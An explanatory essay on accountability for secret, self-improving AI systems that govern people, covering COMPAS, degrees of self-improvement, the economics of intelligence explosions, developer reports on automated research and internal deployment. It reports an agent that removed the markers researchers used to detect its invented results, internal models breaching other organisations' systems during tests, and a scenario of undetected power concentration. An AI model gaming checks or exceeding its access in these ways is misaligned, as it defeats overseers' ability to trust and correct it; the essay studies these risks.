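# Secret, self-improving algorithms in AI systems that govern: concealment, development teams and public accountability

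## Governing AI systems, accountability and the sources of opacity

Governments use artificial intelligence (AI) to help decide who receives a benefit, who waits for trial in jail and who gets a visa. Private companies supply many of these systems and often keep their workings secret. Some systems also change after deployment, because their developers retrain them on new data or because the system itself contributes to its next version. When a system is both secret and changing, people are subject to rules that they cannot read and that may have changed since an inspector approved them. Secret government algorithms exist, and AI developers already use AI to build AI, but nobody has publicly confirmed a system that governs people, has a secret core and rewrites itself. Most of the evidence therefore concerns only one of these features at a time.

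### When software governs

In *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, the political philosopher Seth Lazar (2022) describes power as one-way control, in which one party can shape another's prospects, options and attitudes but the other cannot do the same in return. A benefits office has this kind of power over a claimant whose rent depends on the next payment.

Computers can increase the degree of such power, widen its scope and concentrate it in fewer hands. Lazar's example of concentration is COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Before such programs, people could influence bail decisions across many American jurisdictions only through legislatures and courts. The head of the company that sells COMPAS can now influence them by telling engineers to prefer one understanding of fairness to another. The people who design,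 buy and run the software hold this power and exercise it through the software.

Lazar's later work calls this "governing", which *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) summarises as settling, implementing and enforcing the norms that determine how institutions function. Both public agencies and private companies that police online behaviour govern in this sense. A governing AI system is therefore one whose outputs wholly or largely determine how public or comparable power is used over people.

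The words "largely settle" matter because software influences decisions to different degrees. Sometimes it only advises. American judges and parole boards consult reoffending scores from tools such as COMPAS when sentencing or considering early release, as *Algorithmic fairness* describes. In other cases an official can overrule the score, but the score usually decides the outcome. Under the First Step Act of 2018, a US federal prisoner generally needs a minimum or low score on PATTERN, the Bureau of Prisons' risk tool, to use earned time credits to move out of prison earlier; a prisoner with a higher score needs the warden's approval. And some software decides alone. An ePassport gate at a British airport compares the traveller's face with the passport photograph and opens without any officer's decision, although a traveller whom the gate rejects then sees an officer. Australia's Robodebt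 scheme, since abandoned, applied the same kind of automation to people's debts. Lazar recounts how it sent thousands of collection notices to people whom it had wrongly or rightly marked as overpaid.

Whether a system advises on a decision or settles it depends on what officials do with its output, and a user manual is poor evidence of that. *Algorithmic fairness* reports that defendants with high risk scores lose the chance of a lighter sentence or an early release. If that is the general practice, COMPAS governs in those courtrooms even though a judge signs every order. Counting how often officials depart from the score gives only partial evidence, because a judge who agrees with the score may have reached that view independently. A better test is to give officials the same file with a different score and record whether the decision changes.

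### A benefits agency with 100,000 claimants

An invented example makes the later questions easier to follow. A benefits agency has 100,000 claimants. It buys a system that scores every claim each week for the risk that the claim is false or mistaken, and the agency suspends payment when the score passes a threshold. A caseworker can lift a suspension but seldom does. The vendor keeps the system's workings secret under the contract. Each week the system retrains on the outcomes of recent cases and replaces its own model, and nobody at the agency approves the replacement. (Retraining of this sort is at the modest end of self-improvement, which runs all the way to systems that design their successors.)

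Over a year, the agency acts on 5.2 million scores from 52 successive models. Suppose one weekly update raises the share of suspended claims from 2 to 3 per cent. Another 1,000 people go without their payment, and outsiders cannot tell whether fraud rose, somebody moved the threshold or the new model treats some harmless fact as suspicious.

### What the core algorithm contains, and who holds it

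To find out, an investigator would need the core algorithm, meaning the parts that fix the system's behaviour. People often speak of "the algorithm" as if it were one file in one office. In practice the parts are several and have different holders. The usual arrangement for a purchased system looks like this:

| Part | What it does in the benefits example | Usual holder |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The learned numbers that turn a claim into a score | The vendor, or a separate model developer if the vendor builds on another company's model |
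| Training procedure | The data and steps that produce the weights | The vendor or model developer; the agency often supplies case records |
| Objective | What training rewards, such as catching overpayments or avoiding wrongful suspensions | The vendor, which turns the agency's stated aim into code |
| Surrounding software | Feeds in the claims, applies the threshold, triggers the suspension | The vendor for the source code; the agency may set the threshold |
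| Update rule | Determines when a new model replaces the old one, and on what evidence | The vendor, unless the contract gives the agency a right of approval |

Who holds what matters under American open-records law because the federal Freedom of Information Act reaches only records that an agency controls. According to the Knight Institute's *Transparency's AI Problem*, a vendor that licenses a system to the government will often keep control of the source code, which puts the code beyond the Act, and agencies do not always control the training or input data either. The same essay cites a count in which nearly half of 157 federal uses of AI came from commercial vendors or from partnerships with them. The Act can reach a model that an agency does hold. Litigants used it to obtain a computer model that the Environmental Protection Agency had used to set greenhouse-gas policy.

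So the agency that must answer for a suspended payment may hold only the contract, the case records and the threshold.

### Accountability as a relation

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be a parliament, a court, an audit office, a superior or even a journalist. This definition is narrower than the general sense of "good government" in which the word is often used, and it allows us to check whether accountability exists in a given case.

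Bovens's definition of accountability requires only the possibility of consequences, which can be informal, such as a ruined reputation, as well as formal, such as fines and vetoes. An ombudsman without formal powers of punishment can therefore still be part of an accountability relation. Bovens also denies that transparency amounts to accountability. Open government may give a forum what it needs, but publishing a document online does not oblige anyone to answer questions about it.

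If a parliamentary committee summons the director of the benefits agency to ask about the 1,000 extra suspensions, the first step, explanation, fails. The director has a duty to explain them but lacks the knowledge, which the vendor holds. Unless the contract or a statute says otherwise, the vendor does not have to explain anything to the committee. The committee can keep asking questions, but it cannot tell a true answer from a convenient one, so it has to judge by outcomes. It can conclude that too many people lost their payments, but not whether the cause was a bad choice, careless testing or bad luck, which matters when deciding whether to dismiss the director or fine the vendor.

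A forum can still impose consequences even when information is missing. A committee that controls the budget could cancel the contract because nobody will explain the system, and the threat might produce an explanation. Missing information therefore damages explanation directly and the later steps of accountability indirectly, and how badly depends on what the forum can do to an actor who stays silent. Lazar draws a stronger moral conclusion, that power the public cannot judge lacks legitimacy, but Bovens's scheme identifies the fault without relying on that conclusion.

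### Three sources of opacity

Secrecy is one reason an outsider may not understand a system. Lazar names two others, complexity and inscrutability, drawing on Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016), which classifies the sources of opacity slightly differently.

Secrecy is opacity that exists because someone has decided to withhold information. Lazar's examples include COMPAS, DNA-matching programs in criminal courts, and the ranking algorithms of Google and Meta. Whoever holds the information could end the secrecy immediately by disclosing it to the public or to an inspector.

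Complexity keeps a large system opaque even after full disclosure, because it has so many interacting parts that no single person understands the whole. Burrell's list has the public's lack of technical training in place of complexity. This difference matters in practice because a claimant who cannot read code can hire someone who does, but understanding a system too complex for any one expert takes a team, time and money.

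Inscrutability comes from machine learning. A training process, rather than an engineer, produces the rule that turns a claim into a score, by adjusting the model's weights until its outputs fit the data. The resulting rule may relate billions of quantities to one another, and it may not be linear, monotonic or continuous, which are properties that help people reason about a formula. In a linear rule, each extra unit of income changes the score by the same amount. In a monotonic rule, more income never raises the score at one level and lowers it at another. A continuous rule has no sudden jumps. The vendor may understand a learned rule no better than the claimant does. Lazar adds that even leading researchers often adjust settings until a model performs well on a test, without knowing why it does.

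The three sources usually occur together, which makes it easy to blame one for the effects of another. Two cases pull them apart.

### A published model that nobody can interpret

If the benefits agency's model were a neural network with billions of weights, and its vendor published the weights, the training code and the update rule, a claimant's lawyer could download everything and still not find the reason for a suspension, because it isn't written anywhere in the files.

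Publication would still help the lawyer considerably. She could run the model on her client's claim, change one fact, such as the client's nationality, and run it again. Lazar recommends such counterfactual comparisons to check whether a system treats like cases alike, though he warns that they do not cure structural discrimination. She could also see whether a trivial change in the data reverses the result. An auditor could confirm that the published file produces the scores the agency acted on. A forum could then question the agency about these findings. But they would not supply the agency's justification, and a few hundred tests would not show what the model would produce for the next unusual claim.

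### A secret model that turns out to be simple

By 2018, courts had used COMPAS to assess more than a million offenders, according to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018). Its questionnaire has 137 questions, including whether the defendant's parents ever went to jail, and it produces scores from 1 to 10, where 8 or above is high, according to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*. Defendants have challenged COMPAS in court. Its owner, equivant (formerly Northpointe), does not disclose the full calculation behind the scores.

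Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, found that a simple linear predictor with two features, age and the number of prior convictions, was nearly equivalent to COMPAS. Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?* reports that COMPAS was 65.4 per cent accurate in their study, and a seven-feature version of the simple predictor was 66.6 per cent accurate. A later study, *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, put COMPAS at 65 per cent on the same data set and its own statistical model at 68 per cent.

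The vendor, equivant, objected in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that the risk assessment has only six inputs and that most of the 137 items measure a defendant's needs. It also suspected that Dressel and Farid had built and tested their rule on the same data, which would overstate the rule's accuracy, but it had not yet obtained the study's data and was guessing. Its demand for validation elsewhere is stronger, because the accuracy figures above come from one county in Florida and the rule might not match the risk assessment's accuracy in another state.

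Two programs can be equally accurate and still classify many defendants differently. If each classifies 650 of 1,000 defendants correctly, they may make the same 350 mistakes, or they may make mistakes about entirely different people and so disagree about 700 of the 1,000. Dressel and Farid showed that a simple rule could give courts the same overall accuracy as COMPAS, but they did not show that COMPAS uses that rule. A defendant with a high score still cannot learn from their work how COMPAS calculated it.

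Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, tried to get closer to the calculation. The vendor's documentation describes a weighted sum of two age variables and several "subscales", which condense groups of questionnaire answers on matters such as work, education and past violence, but it omits the weights. Their table of subscales assigns 26 questionnaire items to each of the two reoffending scores. With the two age variables, a score therefore has 28 inputs if one counts items, or five if one counts subscales. Neither figure matches the critics' 137 or the vendor's six, so outsiders could not agree even on the number of inputs.

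Their reconstruction began with defendants who had no criminal history and whose current arrest was their first. These defendants should have the lowest possible score for their age. In the general score, that minimum fell by about 0.056 points per year of age up to 33, by 0.032 from 33 to 50 and by 0.021 after that, whereas the documentation implies a constant rate.

That bend affected a national argument about race. The news organisation ProPublica concluded in 2016 that COMPAS gave Black defendants higher scores even after allowing for criminal history, age and sex. Its regression assumed a straight-line effect of age, a description that came from the vendor's manual and that nobody outside the company could check. If Rudin and colleagues are right about the bend, the description was mistaken and this particular inference fails, though they concede that only the program's designers could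 confirm their reconstruction.

COMPAS was also opaque largely because it was secret, rather than because it was complex or inscrutable. It grew out of years of sociological research rather than modern machine learning, so disclosing a few dozen numbers would probably explain most of it. Companies defend such secrecy as the reward for developing the tool. Rudin and colleagues reply that researchers have already produced open models that predict reoffending just as accurately, some of them short enough for a judge to memorise.

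## How an AI system can improve itself, and how far this has gone

AI systems that change themselves differ in which parts of the core algorithm they can alter and how much of the work people still do. The benefits agency's system replaces its own model every week, but it cannot invent a better training method. Several companies are trying to build systems that can do this.

### Four degrees of self-improvement

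The mildest degree of self-improvement is retraining on new data, which changes only the model weights and not the training procedure, objective, update rule or surrounding software. The system influences its own retraining because caseworkers investigate the claims it flags, and the outcomes become its next training examples. The vendor can compare the old and new weights. The agency can detect a change without seeing inside the system by resubmitting the same thousand old claims after every update and counting how many scores differ. A claimant cannot make this comparison because they have only one claim and perhaps one score.

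A system can also edit the software around its model and leave the weights alone. Many current products are agents, which are language models that use software tools, such as a file editor, to act over many steps. The surrounding software contains the model's instructions, its tools and the checks on its output, all in ordinary code that the model can rewrite. An agent that handles benefits claims might reword its instruction about which claims look suspicious. Anyone with access to the code could see the edit line by line, but an inspector who compared only the weights before and after would find them identical and might wrongly conclude that nothing had changed.

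At the next degree of self-improvement, AI helps engineers build its successor. Any part of the core algorithm can now change, but people still choose the goals and decide what to release. Employees can see which code and experiments came from the AI. Customers see a new version number and can test the new model, but they can't learn from the tests whether AI wrote 5 per cent or 95 per cent of the code used to build it.

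In a closed loop, a system would choose what to improve, run the experiments, train its successor and put it to work without human direction, and the successor would then do the same. The system could even change its own update rule. Nobody would need to read the changes for the work to continue, so staff might notice the loop only through activity logs and computing bills. *When AI builds itself*, published in 2026 by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for a system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously. By that definition, recursive self-improvement has not begun. Other writers use the term for any technology that contributes to its own progress, so claims that it has begun may refer to very different things.

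### Propose, test and keep

Two systems from 2025 show how software can improve software without anyone first working out why a change should help. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues introduced in a paper of that name, is a coding agent that rewrites the software around its language model. It is named partly after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that would change itself only after proving that the change was beneficial. Nobody can produce such proofs for practical software, so Zhang and colleagues had their system test its changes instead. The cycle starts with an archive containing one agent and runs as follows.

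1. The program picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents that score well and have few descendants.
2. A language model reads the record of the tasks that the parent failed and proposes a change, such as a better tool for editing files.
3. The parent makes the change in a copy of its own code.
4. The copy attempts a set of programming tasks, and automatic tests score the results.
5. If the copy can still edit code, it joins the archive, even when it scores below its parent, because a weaker version sometimes has a stronger descendant.

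After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs, up from 20 per cent at the start. The underlying language model stayed the same, so the whole gain came from the software around it. Anthropic reports that models have since come close to the maximum score on SWE-bench.

The cycle keeps whatever passes the test, even if it isn't what its designers wanted. In a side experiment, Zhang's team asked the system to stop inventing results for tools it had never run. One version got a high score by removing the markers the researchers used to detect invented results. The team found out because it had kept a full record of the changes.

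AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, applies a similar cycle to other programs. An engineer supplies a working program and an automatic way to score it. Google's Gemini models propose edits, the scorer runs each edited program, and a database stores the promising ones as examples for the next round. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* notes that AlphaEvolve's targets included the algorithms that train the models it runs on. It made one routine in Gemini's training 23 per cent faster, which cut the total training time by only 1 per cent. Gemini had sped up its own training, but engineers had chosen the target and written the scorer.

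The same kind of search has become much more powerful since then. Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing fixed checks. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and repeats. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up.

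Anthropic also tried the approach on an open research problem, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Methods were scored by how much they closed the gap between the weak model's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in roughly a week. A team of Claude agents, which proposed their own hypotheses and shared their findings, closed 97 per cent in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. But the method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models, and people had again chosen the problem and the score.

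All of these successes depend on a quick and easy way to tell a better result from a worse one. A benefits system could test thousands of variants of itself to find the one that recovers the most overpaid money, because the accounts record that amount. The accounts don't record whether suspending someone's benefits was fair, so unless somebody builds a good measure of fairness, the system will get better at recovering money and may get worse at everything else.

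### Good's argument and the returns to research

The mathematician I. J. Good set out the classic argument for runaway self-improvement in 1965. He imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines" (quoted in Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, 2025). Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow.

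Progress might not explode even if each machine designs a better one, as Good supposed. If the first redesign makes the machine 10 per cent better, the next 5 per cent, the next 2.5 per cent, and so on, the total improvement never exceeds about 21 per cent. Whether progress explodes or levels off depends on how quickly improvements become harder to find compared with how much each one helps the search for the next.

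Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, set out this contest with an equation that the economist Charles Jones devised in 1995 for innovation in general. Let A be algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers learn to train an equally capable model with half the computation. Let L be the amount of research labour. Then

improvement in A per year = L^λ × A^(1−β)

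The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra labour helps. If λ is below 1, doubling the staff less than doubles the discoveries, perhaps because people duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how fast ideas become harder to find as A rises. Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate, L^λ × A^(−β). If the number of human researchers is fixed and β is positive, this rate falls as A rises.

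Now suppose that AI does all the research and that the amount of research rises in proportion to A, because more efficient algorithms yield more or better artificial researchers from the same computers. This is a strong assumption, which Cunningham and colleagues do not make. It lets us replace L with A, so the growth rate becomes A^(λ−β). Growth speeds up as A rises only if λ is larger than β, that is, if the ratio r = λ/β exceeds 1.

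If λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, then r is 1.2. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.1, or about 1.07, so the next doubling takes about 93% as long. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the second takes 11.2 and the eleventh takes six. In this model, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 15 years, but growth would reach physical limits before then. Forethought, a research organisation, estimates that software could improve by very roughly 12 orders of magnitude, or about 40 doublings.

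With λ = 0.4 and the same β, r is 0.8 and each doubling takes about 1.07 times as long as the last. The second doubling takes 12.9 months and the eleventh takes 24. Progress never stops, but it slows because the difficulty of the research grows faster than the machines' capacity to do it.

A small change in λ separates these two futures, and nobody has measured r precisely enough to tell which to expect. Forethought cites an estimate of 1.2 for r, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, and sees about an even chance that software progress will accelerate by itself once AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues use 1, because algorithmic efficiency and the inputs to research have each roughly tripled every year.

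### What the simple model leaves out

Computing power is the most important omission. An artificial researcher still has to test its ideas, and experiments need chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on experiments and similar work, and only 10 per cent on the final training of models for release. If extra ideas can do little to make up for a shortage of experiments, a million extra researchers would spend most of their time waiting for computing power. An attempt to measure from past data how far one can replace the other was inconclusive.

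The simple model also treats research as a single task. Suppose that training an AI model requires two processes of equal cost and that AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI made that process free, the total cost would fall only by half. Progress would speed up for a time and then stall because of the part that AI could not improve. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt and think it likely. Training time also matters, and Forethought estimates that a new leading model takes about three months to train.

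Other omissions could make the feedback stronger. Better AI earns revenue, which buys chips and data, and AI may help design the chips. These loops take longer than software research because somebody has to build the factories, but Forethought thinks they are more likely to sustain acceleration.

Finally, A measures training efficiency, which can grow faster without speeding up progress in everything people want from AI. Cunningham and colleagues think a near-term acceleration in narrow abilities, such as optimising code, is more likely than a broad one. So an AI system could become far better at improving AI systems without becoming much better at judging a disputed benefits claim.

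Cunningham and colleagues roughly measure how research effort responds to A, instead of assuming that the two rise in step. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results on many tests into one number. With r at 1, acceleration sustains itself only if each percentage gain in efficiency raises research effort by at least the same percentage. Past data suggest that about 15 per cent more efficiency adds one point to the index, so each new point must make research about 15 per cent more productive.

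The index rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8, released in 2026. Anthropic's staff reported that AI had made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, compounded. This is below the threshold, and Cunningham and colleagues think the staff overestimated the gain.

Nine per cent is an average, though, and the latest models may contribute more per point than the early ones did. The 15 per cent threshold is also uncertain. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. If total research inputs now grow much faster than threefold a year while algorithms improve at the old rate, r is below 1 and the threshold is higher. Settling the matter would require figures on how developers divide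 their research spending, which they do not publish.

The public might not notice when AI self-improvement begins to compound. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the process with a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for infections. When the number is above 1, each improvement leads to more than one further improvement of the same size, and the effects compound. The number depends on the structure of the research process and can exceed 1 before any acceleration is visible. New chips and more staff can also produce rapid progress while the number is still below 1.

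### What the developers report

Anthropic and OpenAI both published figures on their own research in September 2026. Anthropic's figures come from a prototype index that grades each kind of research work from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works fully autonomously. At AL4, which Anthropic labels "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent was at AL3 or above, where AI at least collaborates. No area Anthropic measured had reached AL5.

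Claude's share of the work is a poor measure of how much it speeds up research. If the 26 per cent were a share of working time, and Claude did its part instantly while everything else took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. Claude's help with the remaining work would raise that figure, and the time people spend checking Claude's work would lower it. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company compiled the index from internal records, including Slack messages, and acknowledges the risk in using AI to evaluate AI-generated work.

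Earlier figures from Anthropic look more dramatic. Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company added to its codebase in May 2026, and in the second quarter the typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality. The fourfold estimate comes from a poll of 130 research staff, and the company expects the true gain was somewhat lower.

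People at Anthropic still choose the goals, although Claude may be catching up on smaller decisions. The company asked its models what they would have done next at 129 points where a researcher had taken a wrong path. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session had ended, preferred the model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. Anthropic deliberately picked human mistakes, so the comparison is biased towards the models. The rise between the two dates is better evidence that Claude is catching up, provided the judge did not favour the style of newer versions.

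OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can carry out clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take an experienced researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. That figure measures how long the agents ran, so it would rise even if they made no progress. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that it shows how much work the company gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

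OpenAI also reported two findings about the limits of its intern. Over the previous six months, a person had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. People set the priorities, judged the results and decided whether to deploy. On these definitions, both companies are well into the degree where AI helps engineers build its successor, and neither claims a closed loop.

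Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for automated research that requires AI progress to roughly double in pace. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) quotes it as compressing "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Writing code several times faster is not enough to reach that threshold, because code is only one input and the slowest step limits overall progress. Many OpenAI staff believe that agents are speeding up research, but the company expects overall progress to grow more slowly than its counts of code and experiments. Each company judges its own acceleration, and these judgements can rest on limited evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic's judgement of Claude's research ability in February 2026 rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

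Expectations go well beyond these results. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* in May 2026 that a model would more likely than not be able to make a better version of itself, completely autonomously, by the end of 2028. Both companies have an interest in seeming close to that point, since this may attract investors, and perhaps also in seeming a safe distance from it.

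### Measures that outsiders cannot take

Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures that would provide more complete information. Some track how much research AI does, and others track whether people can still supervise it.

| Measure | What it records | Can outsiders estimate it? |
|---|---|---|
| Research tests | AI's scores on tasks such as replicating a paper | Yes, for models they can use |
| Human–AI comparisons | How people, AI and mixed teams do on the same tasks | Yes, at considerable cost |
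| Tests of oversight | How often a company's checks catch deliberate sabotage by AI | No |
| Misalignment tests | Tendencies to deceive, cheat or sabotage | Yes, for models they can use |
| Computing efficiency | The yearly fall in computation needed for a given score | Roughly |
| Staff surveys | How much faster researchers think AI makes them | No |
| High-stakes decisions | AI's part in decisions such as launching a training run | No |
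| Researchers' time | Hours spent on research and on checking AI's work | No |
| Defect reviews | Faults in AI's output, and how much review it had | No |
| Subversion incidents | Real attempts by AI to undermine research | No |
| Headcount | The number, seniority and performance of researchers | Numbers only, roughly |
| Use of computing | How much goes to training, experiments and internal agents | Roughly |
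| Capital share | Computing as a share of research spending | Only in part, from company accounts |
| Permission lists | What AI may do without human approval | No |

Outsiders can mostly test only finished models. These tests show what an AI system could do in research, but a supervisor usually needs to know what it did and who checked the result. That information is in the company's code reviews, activity logs and meeting notes, and outsiders cannot reconstruct it by testing the product. If the company uses a model only internally, outsiders cannot test it at all.

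Companies have reasons to keep such records private. Chan and colleagues rate figures on computing and on high-stakes decisions as highly commercially sensitive, because rivals could infer a company's strategy from them. Reports of defects or sabotage could damage confidence in a company's products. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest that developers report some measures confidentially to governments, or that governments publish only industry-wide totals.

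Even a published figure is hard to verify. Anthropic disclosed that safety work took about 6 per cent of the computing power it used for AI research in one week of July 2026. Nobody outside the company can check what it counted as safety work or whether that week was typical. A developer that feared regulation might understate how much research it had automated, and even honest developers might define a "task" differently. Chan and colleagues recommend that independent organisations collect some of the data by a common method, for instance by running the staff surveys themselves.

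Even good data on how much of the research AI does would not show every large speed-up. Suppose that AI does 95 per cent of the research and people do the other 5 per cent, which is choosing the direction. If that choice is the bottleneck, automating it could speed up progress enormously, but AI's measured share of the work would rise only from 95 to 100 per cent.

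## Secret development teams and what outsiders cannot know

Accountability starts when a forum asks a question, so outsiders need to know enough to ask one. A regulator that knows a developer keeps its computing figures private can ask for them and hold a refusal against the developer, but it cannot ask about a model it has never heard of.

### Deep and shallow secrets

The sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele introduced the terms "deep secret" and "shallow secret" in *Legal Secrets* (1988), a book about disputes between private parties. A secret is shallow if outsiders know or suspect that somebody is withholding information from them, and deep if they have no reason to suspect anything. An employee who hears that her boss held a closed meeting about her work doesn't know what anyone said there, but she can decide whether to try to find out. If she never hears of the meeting, she cannot make that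 decision, however vigilant she is. Scheppele concluded that deep secrets are presumptively unjust.

The benefits agency could keep either kind of secret. If it tells claimants that software scores their claims, a claimant who loses her payment can demand her score or complain to her member of parliament. If its letters mention only a "routine review", she has no reason to do either. The agency could also keep a deep secret inside a shallow one by announcing the scoring system but not the weekly replacement of the model. A claimant who lost a challenge in March would see no point in trying again in April, although a different model would be scoring her claim by then.

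Pozen (2010), in *Deep Secrecy*, applied the distinction to governments and found two categories too few. Some officials know what a secret contains, others know only that it exists, and the public may know neither, so the same secret can be deep for one group and shallow for another. He therefore puts secrets on a scale and measures their depth in four ways:

- how many people know that the secret exists
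- what sorts of people they are
- how much they know
- how soon they know it

One of Pozen's examples is a CIA plot to assassinate a foreign prime minister, which only the agency's leaders and a few White House officials know about. Each extra person who knows makes a leak more likely and gives outsiders more clues to put together. But a handful of Justice Department lawyers might change the outcome more than a roomful of extra intelligence officers, because their job is to enforce the law, which forbids such killings. Timing matters because outsiders can influence a plan only before officials carry it out. Even if the public learns of the plot the day after the assassination, Pozen considers it reasonable to call the plot a deep secret.

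The table applies his measures to four secrets, with illustrative numbers.

| Secret | How many know it exists | What sorts of people | How much outsiders know | How soon | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The weights of a model on public sale | Everyone who follows the subject | Customers, rivals, regulators, journalists | What the model does, but not how | At release | Very shallow |
| An unannounced internal model | Hundreds or thousands | Staff, perhaps contractors and outside testers | That companies keep unreleased models, but not what this one can do | Usually months later | Middling |
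| A classified government project | Often thousands | Officials, contractors, lawyers, perhaps some legislators | The rules for classifying information, and perhaps the general field | Often years later | Middling if legislators know, deep if they don't |
| A self-improvement programme known to ten people | Ten | Senior researchers and executives of one company | That the company would like to automate research | Perhaps only after it succeeds | Deepest |

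The classified project may be a shallower secret than the ten-person programme, even if it concerns more dangerous matters, because it includes lawyers, auditors and sometimes legislators. Adding a lawyer with a duty to report to the board could make the ten-person programme a much shallower secret, while adding an eleventh researcher would make little difference. Pozen expects deep secrets to be rarer in legislatures than in the executive, partly because rival parties in a legislature gain from exposing each other. Nobody in a small research team has that incentive.

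How deep a secret is depends on how one describes it. Pozen's example is the atomic bomb. The programme was a shallow secret in that Americans expected their government to be developing weapons during the Second World War, but a deep one in that hardly anyone expected a nuclear weapon. Similarly, it is no secret that leading AI companies want to automate their own research, because OpenAI and Anthropic publish reports about their progress, but ten people could hide how far the work had gone and what they were using the results for. A regulator who has read those reports would still know to ask whether the company has succeeded.

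### Models that only their developer uses

AI companies commonly have internal models that they have not announced. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, examined what could go wrong with such models in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025). The paper defines internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it, and reports little public evidence about the practice. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. An Anthropic employee said the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, about six months before ChatGPT appeared. OpenAI finished Voice Engine, which generates speech, in late 2022 and did not present it to the public until early 2024.

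Companies may have growing reasons to delay releasing their models. A model that can do the work of scarce AI researchers might be worth more to a company as an internal tool than as a product, and withholding it keeps rivals from studying it. Safe Superintelligence plans to make superintelligence its first product, so it might never release any of the models it builds before then.

Stix and colleagues use the term "privileged access" for the ability to use a model before outsiders can. A developer might give this access to all its staff, selected teams or only a few leaders, and possibly to other AI systems. Restricting access reduces the number of people who could misuse the model, but also the number who would notice misuse. The risk of misuse also depends on what those people can change. For example, an employee who can write the standing instructions that precede every request could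 tell the model always to act in that employee's interest.

"Privileged application" is what the users do with their access. A model can help with routine professional tasks, take over part of a project, or work as an independent employee and eventually replace whole teams. A model that does AI research needs wide permissions to be useful, and these may include the ability to change the code that trains its successor or monitors its own behaviour.

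In 2025, Stix and colleagues could only speculate that internal models ran with weaker safeguards than public ones. Incidents in 2026 supplied some evidence. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, an OpenAI agent that entered an Australian government website in June was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of public models. Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had entered other organisations' systems during security tests, which it ran without the monitoring it normally adds at release. The models did have their safety training, but Anthropic sometimes also tests "helpful-only" versions, which are trained to comply with every request. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Hamit, 2026) reports that one of the three was an internal research model never intended for release. Developers have good reasons to remove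 safeguards in tests, so Anthropic's evidence is weaker for the models that staff use every day.

### From automated research to undetected power

Stix and colleagues describe a path from these arrangements to a dangerous concentration of power. A company assigns its best model to AI research. The model helps build a better one, which takes its place, and the cycle repeats without any public release. Outsiders who judge progress by the products on sale notice nothing unusual, while the few people with access gain abilities that nobody else has.

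In a numerical example, Stix and colleagues assume that algorithms normally become three times as efficient each year and that the company's AI raises the yearly gain to ninefold. The company then makes a normal year's progress in six months, because 9^0.5 = 3. Stix and colleagues describe this as tripling the rate of progress, but it only doubles the rate. Tripling it would mean a 27-fold gain each year, or a normal year's progress every four months.

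After six months of secrecy, this company would be only six months ahead of where outsiders expected it to be. Such a lead is commercially useful but would hardly allow anyone to overpower a government. The more alarming scenario requires progress to compound, and the returns to research may be too low for that.

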